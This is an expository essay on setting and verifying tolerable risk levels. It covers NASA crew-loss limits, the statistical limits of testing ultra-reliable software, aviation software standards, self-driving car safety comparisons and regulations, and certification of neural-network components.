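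The safety panel based its own judgment on how many things a mission would attempt for the first time. In its 2025 annual report, the panel called the plan for Artemis III, then intended as the program's first landing, too risky (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*). It recommended that NASA consider spreading these first attempts over several flights, according to SpaceQ. On 27 February 2026, NASA changed Artemis III to a test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to a later mission, with the landing still planned for 2028.

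SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) reports that in October the panel urged NASA to review the mission architecture because the landers need refuelling. SpaceX's lander needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights before it can leave for the Moon. The crew travels separately and boards in lunar orbit, so a failed refuelling in Earth orbit would threaten the mission's success and schedule more than the astronauts' lives, and the risk of such a failure would barely affect a loss-of-crew figure.

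### Allowing for unknown faults

Analysts calculate a loss-of-crew value by listing the ways in which a crew could die and adding up their probabilities. Anything missing from the list counts as zero. Benjamin and colleagues, whose work NASA funded, tried to estimate how much is usually missing. They removed from the Shuttle model what NASA had learned from its two accidents and compared the result with the full model. By this comparison, the full risk just before Challenger was about five times what a thorough analysis could have found at the time.

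A comparison of early and later failure rates for uncrewed rockets put the total risk of early Soviet rockets of the Molniya and Soyuz family at about ten times the known risk, and that of the American Atlas at about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no excess, because its designers had already replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor. Reactors showed a similar excess, with about four times as many core-melt accidents per reactor-year as the *Reactor Safety Study* had predicted.

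They used these cases to draw up a table of margins for new systems. A margin of 4 means that unknown and underestimated faults add four times the calculated risk, so the total is five times the calculated risk. The last two columns apply the margins to NASA's limits.

| Circumstances | Margin | Calculated risk needed for a limit of 1 in 270 | Calculated risk needed for a limit of 1 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
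| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 30 |
| Little time pressure, familiar technology, safety first | about 1 | 1 in 540 | 1 in 60 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first | about 2 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 90 |
| The same, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 150 |
| Extreme time pressure, with safety far behind | up to 9 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 300 |

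A margin of at least 2 seems appropriate for the lunar landers, because they rely on new technology and NASA is working with both companies to speed up development for a landing in 2028. For the Commercial Crew capsules, GAO describes no test that included such a margin. With a margin of 4, a capsule calculated at exactly 1 in 270 would have an actual risk of 1 in 54, worse than the Shuttle's overall record.

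The margins are based on very few cases, and most rows of the table come from a single family of vehicles. Managers also could not choose the strictest rows without admitting that they put schedule ahead of safety. The method is still better than assuming that nothing is missing.

Recent flights have revealed faults of this kind. Artemis I returned with chunks missing from its heat shield, which NASA discovered only when it inspected the capsule afterwards (The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*). NASA had found that Boeing's capsule met its loss-of-crew requirement, but five years later, on its first crewed flight in 2024, the capsule partly lost control near the space station. The crew survived, but the panel criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap.

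Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of a new vehicle typically halves after about 40 flights, because engineers fix faults as they appear. Hamlin's results suggest less steady progress, since the Shuttle hardly improved until an accident forced NASA to act. At two flights a year, halving the risk would take about 20 years even with steady progress.

### Why flying cannot confirm the limit

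NASA would need about 800 missions in a row without a loss to show with 95 percent confidence that a capsule meets a loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270. At two missions a year, that would take about 400 years. Twelve safe missions, the count SpaceX's numbering had reached with Crew-12, are weak evidence, because a capsule ten times more dangerous than the limit would have a 64 percent chance of completing all twelve safely.

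A loss would be more informative. If the risk were 1 in 270, the chance of losing a crew within the first twelve missions would be only about 1 in 23, so an early accident would cast serious doubt on the calculation. However, engineers would then change the design, so the earlier flights would be a record of a different vehicle.

The looser Artemis limit of 1 in 30 is no easier to check, because confirming it would take 89 missions without a loss of crew, and NASA hopes to make two landings in 2028.

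## Why the strictest targets cannot be confirmed by testing

NASA's 89 missions for a limit of 1 in 30 follow from a general rule about failure-free tests. If a system fails at a constant rate, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−rate × t). For 95 percent confidence, the test must be so long that a system failing at exactly the target rate would pass it only 5 percent of the time:

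e^(−target × t) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 ÷ target.

| Target per hour | Example | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Major failure conditions in airliners | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous failure conditions in airliners | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | ASIL D safety goals in cars | 300 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failure conditions in airliners | 3 billion | 342 years |

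A system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would probably fail the longest of these tests, since it has a 5 percent chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. A system with a tenth of that failure rate would still have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once. After one failure, the total test time needed rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Testers running 10,000 copies at once of a computer that just met this target would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

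Testing can run faster than real time if the system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which testers can replay in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. A flight control computer takes in at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Safety systems that act on demand are much easier to test. Confirming a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ on demand, the upper limit for SIL 4, takes 30,000 simulated demands, or three weeks at one a minute. But the simulated demands must resemble the real ones, and testers must know the right response to each.

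### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a clean record can be trusted. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. They found that

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of running another 10 hours without one, a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of running another million.

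Engineers always know something about a program before testing it, such as who wrote it and how. The formula can include this knowledge, but when the target is very strict, the result depends almost entirely on that knowledge rather than on the test. In the simplest version, the median time to the next failure is the observer's estimate before the test plus the length of the test. To reach a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have started with an estimate of 999,000 hours.

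### Finding and fixing faults

Developers fix each fault as it appears, and statistical models can predict how reliability will grow as a result. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as testers removed its first bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's requirement after testers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because it would cause a failure only once in 100 trillion inputs.

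The faults that remain after testing and repair are mostly those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault has a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a single one, if catastrophic, would exceed aviation's limit by a factor of about 23. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only another long test would reveal.

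### How hardware escapes the limit, and what common causes do to it

Nobody tests a complete hardware system for three billion hours either. Engineers measure each part's failure rate and multiply the resulting probabilities, as with the redundant aircraft parts described earlier. Confirming a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 failure-free hours, which 30 copies of the part can complete in six weeks. If mechanics check all the parts before a one-hour flight and the parts fail independently, the chance that two particular parts both fail during the flight is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, and the chance that three all fail is 10⁻¹².

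Now suppose that some share of each part's failures has a cause that disables all the parts together.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two parts, failures per hour | Three parts, failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Redundancy can reduce the probability of failure, compared with a single part, by at most a factor of one divided by the common-cause share. With a share of 1 in 100, the limit is a factor of 100. The third part then adds almost no protection, and a thousand parts would do no better. The calculated 10⁻¹² would be too low by a factor of a million.

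Measuring the share of failures that have a common cause takes as long as testing the whole system. To claim 10⁻⁹ with three of these parts, an engineer has to show that at most 1 failure in 100,000 has a common cause. By the same rule of three, this requires observing about 300,000 failures, none of them with a common cause. A failure occurs every 10,000 hours on average, so the total is again three billion hours.

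Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that the parts fail independently. They put the parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, isolate them electrically and shield them from the environment. Butler and Finelli consider the assumption of independence reasonable for hardware that wears out or breaks, although nobody can prove it by testing.

### Why software has no such route

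Software doesn't wear out. It fails when its inputs reach a fault that has been there from the start, so the failures look random only because the inputs are. Three computers running the same program will all fail on the same input, which makes the common-cause share 100 percent. (The same goes for a design fault in hardware, so building a complicated function without software doesn't solve the problem.)

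The natural remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and to choose the output by vote. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Later experiments had similar results, though they also found that several versions are more reliable than one.

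Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is difficult, that each version gets a difficult input wrong one time in ten, and that all versions handle the rest correctly. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. They actually fail together on 1 in 10,000, because

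0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Such a dependence can stay hidden for a long time. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system would have about a 92 percent chance of running for a century without a coincident failure. Anyone who concluded from such a run that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

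Mathematical proof avoids testing, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini add that finding a mistake in a proof does not show how often the program will fail.

### Rigour in place of a rate

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by leaving software out of the calculation. RTCA, the American body that writes the industry's software standard, considered numerical requirements for software errors and rejected them. A 1992 draft of its standard DO-178B, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, explains that no existing method of estimating the probability of such errors was trustworthy enough for certification. The current version, DO-178C, instead gives developers a list of objectives to meet, such as tracing every line of code to a requirement. The list is longer for software that could cause more severe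 failures.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³, for reference | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

The limits in the third column do not apply to the software. A manufacturer adds up the probabilities of hardware failures, compares the total with the limit and shows separately that the software meets its objectives. The calculation in effect gives software a failure probability of zero. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

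IEC 61508 links failure rates and development methods more closely, because each SIL stands for both a band of failure rates and a set of methods. A reader could easily assume that software developed with SIL 3 methods has a SIL 3 failure rate, even though nobody has measured it.

Littlewood and Strigini object that if a target comes from a risk analysis, it has to cover failures from every cause, so if software is exempt, nobody has shown that the aircraft is safe enough. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that it does not depend on ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines did this by barring claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety software. If a reactor needs 10⁻⁷, it must have a second protection system of a different kind that fails independently of the first and at most once in 1,000 demands.

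Specialists also disagree about whether software has a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that methods for random hardware failures do not apply to software and overstate its reliability. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples break the conditions of the statistical model, which treats each run as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. The model also requires future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones, so a program's failure-free record in one plant may be no evidence of its reliability in another.

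Ladkin does not think statistics can support the strictest targets either, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. He advised engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate: "Best simply to give them up" (Ladkin, 2005). For more modest targets, Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that measurement is possible in at least one useful case. Ashmore warns that in such cases, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

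### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

There is little evidence that stricter levels produce more reliable software. Fatal airline crashes caused by software that departed from its requirements are extremely rare or absent. (The MCAS software on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had specified.) But this record is weak evidence for the stricter levels, because nearly all critical airliner software has gone through the same process, so there is no comparison group. When British analysts re-examined code from the C-130J military transport aircraft, they found no significant difference in remaining errors between software at levels A and B.

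The computer scientist John Rushby's defence is that rigorous development provides confidence that the program contains no dangerous faults, rather than that it has a low failure rate. A program without faults will not fail, however long it runs. If a developer can justify 90 percent confidence that the program has no such faults, the chance of a failure over the whole life of the fleet is at most 10 percent.

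Combined with a clean record, that confidence goes a long way. Let *p* be the initial confidence that the program is free of dangerous faults, and *x* the chance that a faulty one would survive the period already observed. The chance of another equally long period without failure is

(p + (1 − p) × x²) ÷ (p + (1 − p) × x).

For p = 0.9, this probability is at least 97 percent for any value of x, compared with 50 percent for an observer who knows nothing. For p = 0.5, it is still at least 83 percent. A fleet that starts small and grows could therefore rely at each stage on the hours it has already flown.

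Rushby interprets the 10⁻⁹ limit in a way that does not require measuring a rate. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft considered earlier flies 60 million hours in all, so a condition that just meets the limit has about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring. If a developer is 94 percent confident that the software cannot cause the condition, the chance that it will is no higher than that.

The 94 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known, its chance of succeeding in the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92 percent after ten projects. They found this disappointing, although it would be nearly enough for Rushby's purposes. However, the formula assumes that the projects are alike and that the ten programs are known to have been successes, which only very long use could show.

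Critics therefore regard the link between levels and rates as a convention. The permitted probability of a catastrophic condition is a hundred times lower than that of a hazardous one, but level A has only two more objectives than level B. Level A also requires more of the checks to be independent, and testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These precautions are sensible for the most dangerous software, but there is no evidence that they reduce failures a hundredfold. Even if the rates are fictitious, the levels are useful because they give developers a reason to spend the most effort where a failure would do the most harm.

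### Downer on service experience

Airliners seem to be about as reliable as the calculations predict, which is puzzling if the calculations cannot be trusted. Downer tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that tests and models can always contain undetected errors, so reliability this high ought to be impossible to achieve. For example, engineers test whether a jet engine can withstand swallowing birds by firing freshly killed ones into it from a cannon, and they still argue about the right kind, number and speed of bird. Such small doubts matter when the claim is one failure in a billion hours, although they do not for most purposes.

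Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that, in practice, regulators judge a new airliner by the record of its predecessors. Manufacturers change designs very slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also investigate accidents exhaustively and correct what they find. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress fractures formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliner windows have had rounded shapes ever since. Downer thinks that this knowledge of one kind of aircraft does not transfer to other technologies, or even to a radically different aircraft.

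Service experience can confirm more than any laboratory test, but not the limit for each condition. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies its 60 million hours with no catastrophe caused by a system failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the rate for all such failures together. This is within the total of 10⁻⁷ from which regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ for each condition. If there are a hundred catastrophic conditions, their average rate is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but any one of them could still have a rate fifty times its limit. Confirming 10⁻⁹ for a single condition would take about 37 years of all the world's airline flying at its 2024 level, assuming two-hour flights and that every aircraft shared the same design.

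Downer uses Concorde as his test case. It broke with established designs, only 14 entered airline service, and the fleet had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a much higher rate than conventional jets had. But one crash is weak evidence of the underlying accident rate. If the flights averaged three and a half hours, Concorde flew about 175,000 hours. At the 1960s rate of one severe accident per million hours, it would have had a 16 percent chance of at least one severe accident in that time.

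Others object to the sceptical premise. According to Downer, the historians of technology Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant hold that engineers need useful knowledge, not certainty, and that, in Constant's words, "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer replies that a claim of near-perfect reliability is a claim of near-certainty. His answer to Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation, is less convincing. He takes their finding as proof of how conservative the industry is, but if every innovation that succeeds counts as a small one, the theory is hard to refute.

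Ladkin calls Downer the leading expert on this history but gives more weight to deliberate engineering. After the Comet crashes, and after wings had come off wartime bombers, engineers set out to eliminate such single failures and largely succeeded. This is compatible with Downer's account of learning from accidents, but the resulting knowledge of metals applies to more than one type of aircraft.

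The 737 MAX is a harder case, because Boeing had added a new function, MCAS, to a design with decades of service. The long record of the rest of the aircraft did not show how MCAS would behave with a faulty sensor. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees signs that Boeing's culture has declined. He also concedes that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a "light modification".

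Slow improvement is also less dependable for software than for airframes. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large programs eventually levels off, because each new fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

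## Self-driving cars and other learned systems with one job

Human drivers have fatal accidents often enough that a large fleet's service record can show whether self-driving cars are safer. The American rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, which is 360 times aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. Self-driving cars also do one job that people already do on the same roads, so the human record can be the starting point for a target.

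Much of the software in these cars is learned, meaning developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. Such a network can misjudge a situation even when nothing has broken. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this kind of error, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, does.

### Acceptance criteria and the positive balance of risk

ISO 21448 calls these errors functional insufficiencies. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, divides them into specification faults, such as a situation nobody thought of, and implementation faults, such as a sensor that sees poorly in certain conditions. The developer first chooses an acceptance criterion, for example a maximum death rate, and then derives validation targets, the test results that would show the car meets it. The standard leaves the number to the developer but mentions several principles for choosing one,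 including ALARP, the French railway rule GAMAB ("at least as good overall") and a positive risk balance.

The requirement of a positive risk balance comes from Germany, where a government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that automated driving should be licensed only if it promises less harm overall than human driving. If human drivers would cause 100 deaths on certain roads, a system that prevents 60 of them but causes 10 new ones has a positive balance, because 50 people die instead of 100. European Union rules are stricter because the manufacturer must show that risk does not rise in any safety-relevant scenario, as well as overall. The system in this example would fail if all 10 new deaths happened in one scenario that human drivers handle well.

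A developer can split a criterion into parts that are easier to test. Suppose a car is allowed to miss a pedestrian in its path once in 10 million encounters, and it does so only if its camera and radar both fail. Each sensor is then allowed to fail about once in 3,200 encounters, which takes roughly 10,000 successful encounters to confirm. JRC accepts this split only if the design gives grounds to treat the failures as independent, but heavy rain could blind both sensors at once. Alternatively, a developer can simulate many scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs, which requires good data on rare events.

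### Choosing the human baseline

The average driver is the easiest baseline. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American fatal crash rate has stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Suppose that drunk drivers are involved in 30 percent of deaths, which is close to the American share, and drive 2 percent of the miles. The rate for everyone else is

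1.2 × 0.70 ÷ 0.98 = 0.86 deaths per 100 million miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, partly because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Even if drunk drivers covered 10 percent of the miles, the sober rate would still be 0.93, so the missing mileage matters less than one might expect.

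A careful and competent driver is harder to quantify because nobody is careful all the time. In simulations, Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who always watches the hazard, but no crash statistics exist for such a driver. The table assumes half the average rate for this driver. Its last column is three divided by the target, which is the rule for failure-free tests.

| Baseline | Required margin | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence |
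|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | None | 1.2 | 250 million |
| Sober driver | None | 0.86 | 350 million |
| Careful and competent driver | None | 0.6 | 500 million |
| Careful and competent driver | Ten times safer | 0.06 | 5 billion |

The baseline changes the target by a factor of two and the margin by a factor of ten. JRC lets manufacturers account for the public's lower tolerance of crashes by machines and suggests tightening the criterion over time, but it gives no figure for the margin.

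### Matching roads and crashes

Human crash rates also vary widely from place to place. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A car that only matched Phoenix drivers would seem much safer than humans if it were compared with San Francisco drivers. Waymo therefore uses local records, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

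Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises their rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82.

A mismatch of units can cause a larger error. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 1.7 times as dangerous. Deaths per mile have a similar problem, so the targets in the table above are somewhat stricter than parity with human drivers.

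### RAND's calculation and the mileage since

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing other claims, such as that the cars were slightly safer than human drivers, could take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

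Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly RAND's figure. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so the public bore the risk while the evidence was being collected.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Waymo's researchers published two comparisons of its cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In the first, covering 7.1 million miles, they found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

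Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. The intervals in this table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and do not include uncertainty in the human rates.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
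| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |
| Injury, one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

Rear-end collisions fell least, probably because a car has little control over the driver behind it. They would make up 17 percent of the human drivers' injury crashes but are 48 percent of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all American operators. It does not use mileage, so it cannot measure how often cars crash, but its results agree with the large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

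Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

These results are strong when compared with the average-driver baseline. They come mostly from one company's researchers, though anyone can repeat the analysis using public crash reports. They also pool every version of the software, so they describe the fleet's history better than they describe the latest release.

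### Why the data cannot yet settle the question of deaths

At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's mileage. Even zero deaths over that distance would show only that a fleet's true rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely better than average. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. Any fatal crashes would be among the three in its most serious category. If all three were fatal, its death rate would be close to the national average.

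Deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries, because a system could eliminate the common crashes and still make a rare, deadly mistake that no human would make. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Humans had caused all of these crashes, so the test could not reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

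Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, its total would pass 395 million early in 2027, enough to show a death rate below the national average if no more than one person had died by then.

### What the new rules require

| Rules | Comparison | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, June 2026 | A competent and careful human driver | None |
| European Union | Manual driving and comparable transport services | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an example |
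| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | None |
| United States, federal | No comparable regulation as of March 2026 | None |

The UN adopted its rules for self-driving cars in two versions, one that binds countries whose regulators approve vehicles before sale and one that countries such as the United States, Canada and China may adopt. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that both versions require a safety case, a documented argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, but set no fixed performance figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative described the rules as relying more on safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

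Manufacturers have to work out what "competent and careful" means. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have them explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may model a reference driver or define the behaviour expected of one. Two companies could therefore meet the same rule even if their cars had different death rates.

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The provisions listed in the notice include no numeric target. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the United States had no federal regulation like the EU's.

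A footnote to the EU's 2022 regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The footnote doesn't include the calculation, but a rough check gives a similar figure. The EU has about 20,000 road deaths a year and about 250 million cars. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, that is 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 10⁻⁷ to the nearest power of ten. JRC points out that the number does not reflect careful and competent drivers, although under the regulation manufacturers should consider them where data exist.

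Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking but did not change the footnote. It also began to lift the cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, first for automated parking. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, 1,500 cars that each run for 3,000 hours a year would cause about one death every two years, and a million such cars would cause 300 a year.

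### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have kept their existing failure limits for learned components, including 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic conditions. Showing that a component meets them is difficult because developers can't trace the individual weights of a neural network to requirements, as they can with lines of ordinary code. EASA's guidance replaces this tracing with "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the training data, the training process and how well the network performs on new data. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, have a joint working group on a process standard for the industry. As with DO-178C, following the process does not show how often the component will fail.

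*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a case in which researchers proved exact safety properties of a neural network for an aircraft collision avoidance system. This method becomes impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

A designer can also put a conventional monitor around the network. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor can miss no more than 1 in 100,000 of those errors to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. It must therefore not fail in the same situations as the network.

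### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl want to separate the value judgment from the measurement. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, that the system must withstand. The developer would then run a statistical test that treats the system as a black box.

The test makes many slightly altered copies of an image that the network classifies correctly. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores fit a normal distribution, or can be transformed to fit one, the test calculates how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. It then averages the results over many images and adds an allowance for sampling error.

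Their example is a camera system that detects pedestrians and brakes automatically. They take the target δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour from aviation and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The limits below use invented weights and equal shares.

| Condition | Share of operating time | Highest failure rate while it lasts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5 percent | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
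| Scratched lens | 1 percent | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sensor noise | 100 percent | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The example is a proof of concept, and no real braking system has such a certificate. The sampling allowance alone would probably prevent one. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is very conservative. To confirm δ = 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence, it requires

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

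even if the measured failure rate is zero. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The test also measures failures per image, while the target is per hour, and a camera may take 100,000 images an hour.

The assumption that scores follow a normal distribution is another weakness. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to scores six standard deviations above the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1 percent of exact results on small networks. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of 5 percent, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. They acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and that the certificate does not cover conditions outside ε. Because the test begins with correctly classified images, a network that misses 1 pedestrian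 in 1,000 in perfect conditions could still pass.

The first stage is more useful than the second because it requires an authority to state publicly what failure rate it will accept. None of the rules for self-driving cars does this firmly. The developer could then choose a more practical test, or the authority could choose a target closer to the human crash rate.

### What made these derivations possible

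Miles driven measure exposure in the same way for human drivers and machines. Governments counted crashes and miles before driverless cars existed, and people can see, classify and report a crash. The task is also limited, because each car may drive itself only on certain roads and in certain conditions. The UN rules assume that a car does not keep learning while it drives, so its behaviour changes only when the developer releases new software.

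A derivation cannot be completed if any of these is missing. The sober-driver baseline has no reliable mileage data, and the comparison of deaths has too few events. Aircraft networks have a strict limit, but there is no practical way to measure whether they meet it. Levy and Perl add that AI is moving into work such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where they see no accident record from which to derive a failure rate and no agreement on what rate people would accept.

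## Choosing a tolerable level of risk for general-purpose AI

A society can decide how much risk it will accept from general-purpose AI before anyone knows how to measure that risk. The NRC did something similar in the 1980s, when it set safety goals for reactors that had no record of fatal accidents. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers mostly act on what a model can do. A model's capabilities show that a harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

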